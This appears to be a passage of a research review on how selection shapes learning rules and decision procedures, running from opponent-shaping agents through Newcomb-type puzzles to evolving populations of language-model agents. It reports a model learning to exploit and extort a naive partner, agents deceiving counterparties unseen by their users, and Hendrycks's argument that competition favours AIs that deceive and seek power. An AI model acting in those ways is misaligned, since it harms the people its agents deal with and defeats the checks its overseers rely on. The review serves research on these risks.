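If each agent's number of successors is proportional to its payoff, LOLA grows from 1% of the population to a majority in 12 generations, and M-FOS does so in 7. Naive learners earn more as LOLA spreads, because LOLA teaches them to cooperate, but they still earn less than LOLA agents. Their payoffs fall as M-FOS spreads. In both cases the population's average payoff ends near 7.

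The M-FOS row combines results from two kinds of training, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) points out. Agents trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while agents trained against other M-FOS agents learn to reciprocate. A single agent in a mixed population would have to work out which kind of partner it faced.

Even if exploiters never learned to reciprocate, they would eliminate naive learners. Mutual defection gives the lowest joint payoff in this game, so two exploiters average at least 4 each, above the naive learner's 3.58. But if they get only 4 from each other, payoffs after the takeover are about the same as before it, and a reciprocating type could invade next.

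Naive learners are vulnerable to shapers because they adapt. An agent that defects unconditionally never gets less than 4, and no shaper can get more than 4 from it. In a population of unconditional defectors, a shaper can gain only by meeting other shapers. Refusing to adapt therefore protects an agent, as a visible commitment does.

Foerster and colleagues thought LOLA might be a stable choice of learning rule. They tested a more sophisticated learner that anticipates a LOLA partner's update, and it got 6.49 against LOLA, less than LOLA gets against itself. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS did better, getting 7.81 against LOLA and leaving LOLA with 3.73, which is enough for M-FOS to invade and replace LOLA. The M-FOS results come from the better of two optimisation methods. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA got 6.91 and 6.94 against each other, and M-FOS would be stable by a margin of only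 0.03.

Results from the dilemma may not carry over to other games. Lu and colleagues also tested Chicken, in which two players drive at each other. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1, and if neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA learns to go straight, which earns it 0.94 against naive learners, but two LOLA learners crash so often that each averages −85.96. LOLA therefore invades a population of naive learners but stops at about 1% of it. M-FOS averages −0.01 against itself and would take over completely.

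### Shaping language models

Language models trained naively against each other have the same problem as simpler learners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that this training led models to the greedy payoffs in every social dilemma tested, and used Advantage Alignment as the remedy.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could exploit another's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token. The naive learner saw the last round and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes. Its prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which let it detect that its partner was changing.

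In this prisoner's dilemma, players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. After training, two naive learners scored 1.00 each. When a shaper was paired with a naive learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10, so the learner almost always cooperated while the shaper almost always defected. The shaper cooperated often at first, then gradually stopped. Its success didn't depend on how cooperative its partner was initially. Giving a naive learner a count of outcomes within the current episode didn't produce this effect, and both players ended up defecting.

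Under the replicator equation, shapers displace naive learners. A rare shaper among naive learners earns 3.96, while the naive learners earn 1.00 with each other, so shapers invade. Once shapers are common, naive learners can't invade back, because a naive learner among shapers earns 0.10 and two shapers can't average less than 1 each. The main experiments never pair two shapers, so they don't show whether the final population earns 1 or 3.

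In the other games the missing payoff can matter more:

- In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the shaper gets 0.99. Two shapers must average zero, which beats the −0.99 of a naive learner, so shapers take over.
- In this study's version of Chicken, naive pairs average 2, while a shaper gets 2.98 and its partner 1.01. Shapers take over if they average more than 1.01 with each other. If they always crashed, at −5 each, they would stop at 14% of the population.
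- In the stag hunt, two players gain most by both choosing the riskier option. Naive pairs average 1.30 because most settle on the safe one. With one shaper present, both players get 3.96.

In the stag hunt result, shapers have an advantage when they are rare. But once shapers are common, naive learners get almost all of the same gain, so selection against naive learners is weak.

A shaper can also promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one shaper a reward of 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and its partner's average payoff rose to 2.86. Measured in the original payoffs, that shaper must have earned about 3 per round, so it too would invade a population of naive learners earning 1, though more slowly than an exploiter earning 3.96.

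These experiments used one small model and fixed moves, with no conversation between the players. The measurements also begin after training, so they leave out what the shaper gave up while teaching its partner to cooperate.

### When learning rules themselves evolve

That early sacrifice can decide which learning rule spreads. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let learning rules compete. A selfish learner tries a slightly altered strategy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. A learner using the competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, keeps a change if it either raises the two players' total payoff or narrows the gap between their payoffs. Narrowing the gap takes priority when one player is well ahead.

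In 100,000 simulated pairs with a benefit of twice the cost, as in the standard payoffs, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Team learning can also escape from mutual defection, while Advantage Alignment does not. Two defectors earn the same, so the team learner has no payoff gap to close and accepts changes that raise the total. It begins to cooperate occasionally and eventually finds a strategy that rewards cooperation enough for the selfish partner to change too. Two selfish learners that started with unconditional defection never escaped.

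Team learners shape their partners without modeling how those partners learn or trying to exploit them, which makes them poor at eliminating selfish learners. If mixed pairs and pairs of team learners all earn about 7, and selfish pairs about 4.2, team learners spread from any starting share. But a selfish learner earns less only when it meets another selfish learner, so the selfish share would take about 230 generations to fall from 10% to 1%, compared with 4 generations against M-FOS. A small difference between what the two learners in a mixed pair earn could stop the decline or speed it up.

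McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning does well when learning rules and strategies change at similar speeds, but that team learners routinely invade when learning rules change more slowly. This is probably because a team learner gives up payoff at first and recovers it only after its partner has adapted, so a comparison of payoffs made too early includes only the loss.

### Learning to shape within a single encounter

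LOLA and M-FOS treat the shaper and the naive learner as separate kinds of agent. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that act as both. Their agents are sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during an encounter by reading the record of play, without changing their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner it faced.

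Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested. Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to the best reply within an episode. They froze that agent and trained a second against it. The second learned extortion, because the first agent's quick adaptation made it exploitable. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in their weights. This agrees with the mechanism Meulemans and colleagues had proposed for learning-aware agents, in which agents learn extortion from playing naive partners and mutual extortion turns into cooperation.

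The extorters in the payoff table earned only 4 from each other because their policies were fixed. Two extorters that can still learn can earn more, since each gains by cooperating more with a partner that reciprocates.

Training with varied partners was essential to cooperation. Agents trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told at the start whom they were facing, since they had no need to adapt during play and so gave their partners nothing to shape. Lu and colleagues also varied the partners of their M-FOS agents, which began training entirely against naive learners and moved gradually to other M-FOS agents, because direct training between shapers was unstable.

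This complicates the takeover predicted by the replicator equation. The equation treats a shaper's payoff against other shapers as fixed, but that payoff depends on whom the shaper trained with. If successors inherit trained weights, shapers can eliminate naive learners and keep cooperating. If each generation has to learn from scratch against the current population, eliminating naive learners and fixed strategies removes the partners that made cooperation learnable. New agents would then train only against other learners, and agents trained that way defected in Weis and colleagues' experiments. The fixed strategies lasted in that training pool because the experimenters kept supplying them, regardless of what they earned.

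## Does winning under selection show that a procedure is rational?

Opponent shapers displace naive learners, one-boxers grow rich among accurate predictors, and causal agents displace functional ones in a dilemma where nobody can tell the types apart. Whether such victories show that a procedure is rational is an old dispute, and philosophers have mostly argued it over Newcomb's problem. David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had taken to taunting two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, sets out the argument behind the taunt in three steps:

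1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem and CDT does not.

A simpler version of the argument starts from the premise that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return. If the predictor is 90% reliable, one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000 and two-boxing has an expected return of $101,000. But expected return in this sense is the evidential expected value, so the premise assumes that EDT is right.

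The argument extends to populations. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and agents leave successors in proportion to their winnings. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so one-boxers grow from 1% of the population to 48% in one generation and 99% in two. This spread adds no evidence beyond the winnings themselves that one-boxing is the better procedure, because it is the same difference counted in successors instead of dollars. Anything that explains the winnings without appealing to rationality also explains the spread.

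### Unequal opportunities

Causal theorists have such an explanation. One-boxers are richer because they usually face a full box, while two-boxers usually face an empty one. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 could not have got more. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978, and Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it.

Wells supports it with a parallel problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but a reliable observer has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue loses $1,000 a month by leaving the small box, because the choice has no effect on eye colour. A theory that recommended one box here would be bad, but if its followers tended to have blue eyes, they would be richer than the followers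 of a sensible theory, and the three-step argument would vindicate it. EDT is not such a theory, because an evidential agent who knows its own eye colour takes both boxes.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain and predicts one-boxing if it finds a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. According to Wells, one-boxers are then rich because of that property, just as Blue is rich because of blue eyes.

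At first, selection has the same effect in both problems. In Bluecomb, blue-eyed one-boxers replace green-eyed two-boxers almost at once. But a blue-eyed two-boxer gets $1,001,000, so if such agents appear, they slowly replace the blue-eyed one-boxers. With an advantage of 0.1%, they take about 4,600 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population. Selection therefore corrects the mistake, provided that offspring can inherit the eye colour without inheriting one-boxing.

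The same thing happens with the brain scan if an agent can have the neural property and still take both boxes. As the descendants of such mimics spread, the scan stops predicting anything. No agent can mimic a one-boxer when the predictor runs the agent's own procedure, so one-boxers stay ahead however long selection continues. The parallel with eye colour is therefore weakest for this kind of predictor, although a causal theorist will still say that the box was full or empty before anyone chose.

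### A contest with equal opportunities

Wells thinks that wealth is sometimes relevant to rationality. If everyone has the same opportunities, a persistent difference in earnings may well reflect the quality of their decisions. Lewis looked for a case with equal opportunities in which evidential agents do worse, and concluded that there was none. Wells offers one, called Newcomb Coin Toss.

A box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on a fair coin. An agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and buying it doesn't change what is inside. A predictor has foreseen whether the agent will buy, and controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to buy. Otherwise, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the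 light. The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose an evidential agent believes the predictor is perfect. If it sees the light on, it reasons that if it buys, the predictor must have foreseen this, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying is therefore worth $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, so it is worth about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. The agent therefore expects to buy whether the light is on or off, and to lose $2,000 on average. It prefers to pay the fee, stay ignorant and take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average.

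A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average. A functional agent could do the same, since the coin alone determines the contents and no rule for buying does better than never buying. If every agent also had $10,000 from elsewhere, causal agents would average $11,000 and evidential agents $9,000, and causal agents would grow from half the population to 99% in 23 generations.

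Defenders of EDT can reply that EDT agents lose only because they can't bind themselves to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that causal agents in this problem can't bind themselves either and still do better, so the lack of that ability can't explain the difference. Letting agents bind themselves would change their options, and so the problem. Wells's argument is strong against EDT but much weaker against one-boxing, because functional agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and lose nothing here.

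### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that the wealth of evidential agents doesn't vindicate EDT, but on the different ground that their success doesn't generalise. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor, while agents who follow some third theory can end up richer.

Greene proposes that philosophers judge decision theories as pharmacologists judge drugs, by their effects, using thought experiments in place of trials. The result depends on what the experiment varies. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. In an experiment that varies the act and holds Friday's deposit fixed, accepting leaves everyone $1,000 richer. In an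 experiment that starts before Friday and varies the agent's decision theory, theories that recommend refusing lead to about $1,000,000, and theories that recommend accepting lead to about $1,000. According to Greene, causal one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which of these experiments to run.

Comparing outcomes as we vary an agent's theory doesn't favor acting on every correlation. In the smoking problem, neither the choice nor the theory behind it affects whether the agent has the gene, so a theory that forbids smoking only deprives the agent of a pleasure. Bluecomb is similar, because adopting a theory doesn't change anyone's eye color.

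Selection resembles the experiment on theories, since whole inherited procedures vary and their users' earnings determine which become common. But selection does not meet Greene's conditions for a fair test, which are that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to think, and that the rewards do not depend on the theory's name. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, the deaths would be no more evidence against CDT than a poisoner's killing of patients who take a flu drug would be against the drug.

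All three conditions can fail in a population. In the simulations of Kaznatcheev and colleagues, agents cooperated because they misrepresented the payoffs, so judging their reasoning by how many successors they left would credit it with an effect of their false beliefs. A procedure can also die out because it takes too long to run, which matters for choosing a procedure to use but not for deciding which act is ideal.

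Greene also excludes cases in which the prediction was made before the agent was born. No theory the agent adopts can have caused such a prediction, so the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's reasoning. But selection works through what parents pass on, and a lineage would still prosper if its inherited dispositions led a predictor to fill the boxes of its unborn members. Selection would therefore favour the disposition to take one box, even though Greene would not count this as a success for the theory that recommends it.

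Greene leaves open whether any theory does best in every appropriate test, but suspects that none does. He still judges theories by their success, but claims only that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the problem at hand. A theory is a better guide the more it outperforms its rivals across the problems under study. Winning in one mix of problems is therefore weak evidence that a theory will win in another.

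### Averages and single choices

In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution*, Elliott Sober (1998) argued that biologists' shortcut of asking what a rational animal would do fails for cooperation. In his view, this is because selection depends on the average payoffs of types, whereas a deliberator compares the acts open to it.

The standard payoffs show the difference. Suppose half a population cooperates and assortment is 0.7, so that cooperators meet other cooperators 85% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 15% of the time.

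| Chance that the partner cooperates | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (a cooperator's partners) | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 15% (a defector's partners) | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Cooperation spreads under selection because cooperators earn 6.1 on average and defectors earn 4.9. A deliberator who takes its partner's behaviour as given instead compares payoffs within a row, 6.1 with 9.1 or 1.9 with 4.9, and defects, although no type in the population earns 9.1 or 1.9. If assortment were zero, both comparisons would favour defection.

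The mismatch between selection and rationality disappears if the deliberator reasons evidentially from the pairing proportions alone, and Sober made his conclusion conditional on the principle that a rational agent never chooses a dominated act. But the spread of cooperators is not independent evidence for EDT, because someone who already rejects evidential reasoning will conclude that selection and rationality differ in this case.

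Sober also compared deliberation with selection in the repeated dilemma. Suppose two players know they will play ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 70 each, but a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 73 against tit-for-tat. If everyone defects in the last round, a player does better by defecting in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A deliberator can work through these steps before playing and defect from the start. Selection can take a step only if a suitable variant appears. An agent that always defects earns only 46 against a tit-for-tat player, so if no variant can count rounds, tit-for-tat persists. Its survival depends on which variants existed, and doesn't show that a player who can count rounds should cooperate in the tenth.

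According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Samir Okasha discusses five areas besides cooperation where adaptation and rationality may diverge: fairness, trust, intransitive preferences, risky choice, and choices between sooner and later rewards.

### Advice that leaves its followers worse off

Defenders of FDT and related theories think that causal theorists give up too much. They argue that a decision theory is supposed to help agents get what they want, so one whose advice reliably leaves its followers worse off has failed. Topper would set aside disputes about which theory makes the most metaphysical sense and adopt whichever maximises utility most effectively, until another surpasses it. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational only if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Greene adds that if agents have the same goals, abilities,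 beliefs and luck, it is odd to regard one agent's rationality as a handicap.

Greene also rejects the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone it predicts will take one box, whatever their reasoning. He thinks causal theorists who judge acts by their effects should instead accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

However, success is a hard standard to turn into a theory. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents carry out plans they earlier resolved to follow. Such an agent takes one box if it knew of the prediction in advance, but both boxes if it first hears of the problem afterwards. Christopher Meacham instead proposed following the strategy one would have bound oneself to before receiving any evidence. If the agent evaluates strategies causally, the best one depends on whether the prediction is still in the future,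 and Greene doubts that an agent without evidence could assign a probability to that. He suggests that FDT might avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on time, but he thinks its success still has to be tested like any other theory's.

Intuition does not settle the question either. Greene notes that one-boxing when the contents of both boxes are visible seems rational to many people who work on artificial intelligence, while the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls it insane.

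Causal theorists accept a difference in earnings as evidence that a procedure is rational if the agents had the same opportunities, while success-first theorists accept it if the decision theory itself produced the difference under Greene's conditions.

| Contest | Who earns more | Evidence for a causal theorist? | Evidence for a success-first theorist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-boxers | no, opportunities differ | yes |
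| Bluecomb | blue-eyed one-boxers | no, opportunities differ | no, the theory doesn't affect eye colour |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | causal agents | yes, against EDT | yes, against EDT |
| A demon kills causal agents | everyone else | no, opportunities differ | no, the demon targets a theory by name |
| Dilemma without signals, 80% functional | causal agents | yes | depends on who changes theory |

In every row, the type that earns more spreads, so its spread alone doesn't reveal which kind of victory it was.

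The last row is the hardest for defenders of FDT. Causal agents earn more in that case even though everyone has the same chance of meeting a cooperator. A single functional agent would gain by switching to CDT, but all of them would lose if they switched together. A defender of FDT will say that the joint switch is the relevant comparison, because agents who run the same decision function make one decision between them. A causal theorist will say that no agent can make the others switch. Further rounds of selection could not settle this, since both sides already agree on what everyone would earn in either case.

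## Would selection push populations of AI agents toward one procedure?

Selection among AI agents needs an equivalent of reproduction, and for now people supply most of it. Developers keep some models and retire others, users switch assistants, and firms copy the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before each task) of an agent that did well. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that agents built on language models will meet the usual conditions for natural selection. They vary because their base models and prompts differ, later agents inherit from earlier ones, and users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks most effectively.

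Earlier calculations assumed that an agent's own payoff decides how many successors it has. With AI agents, someone else's satisfaction usually decides.

| How agents spread | What decides it | Whose payoff that is | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep or retire models | test results, revenue, complaints | the developer's, and through it the users' | agents that serve the developer's users taken together |
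| Users switch | how well the agent did for them | the user's | agents that win for their user, even at a stranger's expense |
| Firms copy prompts or weights | profit | the owner's | profitable agents, with whatever else their prompts or weights contain |
| Developers train on other models' outputs | which texts they collect and keep | that of whoever judges the texts | reasoning that reads well, whether or not the model acts on it |
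| Agents copy themselves | whether they obtain money and computers to run on | the agent's own | agents that gather resources, as in biology |

### Whose payoff counts?

The difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose two models share a market, their agents meet at random, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. One model serves 60% of users and always cooperates, and its rival always defects. Users of the cooperative model average 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6, and users of the rival average 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6, so users who compare results will switch to the rival.

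The developer of the cooperative model may reach the opposite conclusion. If it released a version that defects, all its users would drop to 4, so a developer that compares whole releases keeps the cooperative version as long as it serves more than half the market. But if it tries the new version on 1% of its users, those users average about 7.6, so defection looks better. A small trial resembles act-level training because it leaves out what happens when every copy changes.

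If one developer's model served both sides of every interaction, cooperation would raise its users' average satisfaction whatever the partner did, even without assortment.

Satisfaction also differs from payoff because people can reward only what they notice. If nobody finds out, an agent that wins a contract by deceiving the other side pleases its user as much as an honest agent does. Users and developers are then like cooperators facing mimics, and their checks have to catch deceit often enough to make it unprofitable.

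### How AI populations differ from animal ones

A few models run as a great many instances, so copies often meet. Assortment arises when an operator runs many instances of one model together. If 60% of an agent's meetings are with those instances and the rest are random, r = 0.6, which is enough for cooperation at the standard payoffs. A large market share does not produce assortment by itself. If one model has 90% of the market and agents meet at random, cooperators and defectors both meet that model 90% of the time, so r is zero.

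Inside one system, however, the operator usually collects both agents' payoffs and can tell them to maximise the total. Causal, evidential and functional agents with that goal will all cooperate, so selection does not favour any of them. Their procedures matter more when copies of a model work for different owners.

Having few models also means having few lineages, which makes chance more important. Chance outweighs a selective advantage smaller than about 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Here N is closer to the number of separately maintained models than to the number of running instances, so if a dozen models compete, an advantage below about 8% may matter less than chance. For example, a developer that retires a model because it is expensive also retires its decision procedure.

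Owners can inspect their agents' code and could let other agents read it too, which would make cooperative program equilibria possible if someone verifies the code. Developers also don't have to wait for a useful mutation. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI could inherit traits acquired during use and improve by design. Developers can even change agents faster than selection can spread a procedure. If users reconsidered their choice of assistant once a month, a takeover as fast as LOLA's would take a year, and developers might have replaced every model by then.

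### Generations of language models

Researchers have let strategies, prompts and whole models compete over generations. None of the experiments described here compared decision procedures.

Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, in which one agent gives up part of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy and played 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. The richest six survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more generous on average, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

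Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The successful runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two failures began with 44% and 47%. This pattern is consistent with a tipping point, but five runs are too few to establish one. All three models are now old. The design also did not separate the effect of selection from a model's tendency to write more generous strategies whenever it revises advice.

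Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 types, and types that scored well gained copies over five phases. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and died out.

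When matches had a 25% chance of ending, the same population did not change. Rounding partly explains this, because a type with two copies could gain a third only by scoring about 12% above average. The tournaments tested whether a strategy suits the length of the match. A selfish causal agent would also cooperate with reciprocators in long matches and defect in short ones, so the results do not distinguish it from its rivals.

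In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until one attitude remained. With ChatGPT-4o's basic strategies, aggression won 14% of runs that started with four agents of each attitude and 66% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents. At the second starting mix, the measured payoffs average 1.94 per round for both aggressive and non-aggressive agents. Selection therefore initially favored neither group, and aggression won about as often as expected from its two-thirds share of the population.

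Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models, three styles of prompt and 500 runs per condition. When the starting mix was even, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the starting mix was mostly aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident, 52% to 77% of runs ended in aggression.

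With Claude Sonnet 4.6's basic strategies, aggression won only 2% of runs from an even start without accidental moves, while cooperative and neutral agents each won about 49%. Cooperative and neutral agents earned almost exactly the same against each other, so chance decided between them. The OpenAI results also suggest that a new release can quickly change a population. Aggression won 14% of these runs with ChatGPT-4o and 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Neither study could have found a lasting mix, because no new variants appeared and each run continued until only one attitude was left.

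*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed new variants. It simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. Users played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and over 2,000 generations they tended to copy the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. Welfare is measured from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

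| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is half the contribution in a group of 4 and about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that some small groups consist entirely of collective users by chance and do well enough to spread their instruction.

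A mix survived in every game, partly because of the assumptions that users' models and instructions occasionally changed at random and that payoffs only weakly affected imitation. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible payoff advantage only 73% of the time.

The winner can also depend on which other agents are present. *CoopEval* (2026) applied the replicator dynamics to a mixed population of models in a public goods game with contracts. Qwen-30B was second best in the even starting mix but second worst after selection had changed its partners.

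### Traits that nobody paid for

The agents in the newest of these experiments never interact. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts. Each answer earned 100 units. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit per output token (roughly a word or part of one), with no fine for wrong answers. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using prompts that the model had adapted from those of profitable survivors.

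Agents began with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, and at that level they lost a little over 200 units per round in either market. In the first market, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and accuracy rose to 94%. In the second, token use fell to 160 and accuracy to 10%. Accuracy fell because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes, even though wrong answers were not rewarded.

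Random replacement without any payments raised accuracy from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the way the model rewrites prompts may explain some of the improvement in the first market. The collapse in the second market went against that tendency, so it is stronger evidence of selection. In eight of ten runs in the second market, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder.

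A decision procedure could spread or disappear in the same way. If checking whether a partner is a copy takes many tokens, a market that charges for tokens will select against procedures that depend on that check, even if nobody prefers one decision theory over another.

Researchers could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' design to test procedures directly. They could write prompts that ask for causal, evidential or functional reasoning, have the agents face copies, predictors and common-cause problems, and spread the prompts that earn the highest payoffs. They would need to check that the prompts changed how agents chose, not just how agents explained their choices.

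### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and militaries will produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and he thinks selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic toward other species. He proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

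*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, whatever the AI's motive. Automating a task and leaving people without jobs counts, even if the AI doesn't know what a human is. This doesn't imply that agents will defect against one another. Evidential or functional agents that cooperated with copies across company lines could gain influence over people more easily than causal agents that undercut each other. Vallinder and Hughes likewise warn that agents representing different firms should not cooperate to fix prices. So cooperation in a donor game is only weak evidence against Hendrycks's argument.

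In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters how far someone directs it from above. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people selected for friendliness and obedience. He expects developers to select for helpfulness even in a highly competitive race. But in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in living things.

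The dispute is largely about who will do the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They think AI that evolves may soon emerge from current trends, and they want people to keep complete control over its reproduction.

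Boudry's comparison with domestication is persuasive for traits that buyers can see and care about. But domestication can fail, as it did in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, where people set the rules and still got agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. A buyer who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them. Domestication is therefore least reliable for traits that are hard to check, which may include an agent's conduct towards strangers.

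### One procedure or a lasting mix?

The case for one dominant procedure is strongest when the ranking of procedures doesn't depend on how common they are. Agents that take one box in Newcomb's problem beat causal agents in any population. AI agents may meet good predictors more often than animals do, because others can run or read their code. Developers can also copy a successful procedure in a single release, and training on one another's outputs may make their models more alike. One procedure could also take over by accident, if the model that uses it outsells others because it is cheaper.

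A mix of procedures could persist partly because of frequency dependence, meaning that a procedure's success depends on how common it is. Users who choose how firmly their agents bargain could recreate the mix of firm and yielding agents from the bargaining example, whereas a developer serving both sides would prefer to forbid firm demands. Different markets can also reward different traits, and new releases keep adding variants before selection among the old ones is complete.

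| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Agents often face accurate predictors or verified code | one procedure that takes one box and cooperates with copies |
| Agents meet at random and cannot identify each other's type | universal defection, possibly by agents with several different procedures |
| Agents send honest but imperfect signals of their type | mostly functional agents, with a causal minority |
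| Users can commit their agents visibly | a lasting mix of firm and yielding agents |
| One developer's model serves nearly everyone | the procedure of that model, whatever its merits |
| Procedures seldom lead to different choices | the mix that history and design happened to leave |

Tasks such as coding or answering questions rarely depend on whether one agent's choice is evidence about another's, so for most current agents, which procedure they follow probably has little effect on how well they compete. That would change if agents with different owners routinely checked one another's code before negotiating. Even then, the same model could follow different procedures under different prompts, so one company's dominance would not guarantee that all agents used the same procedure.
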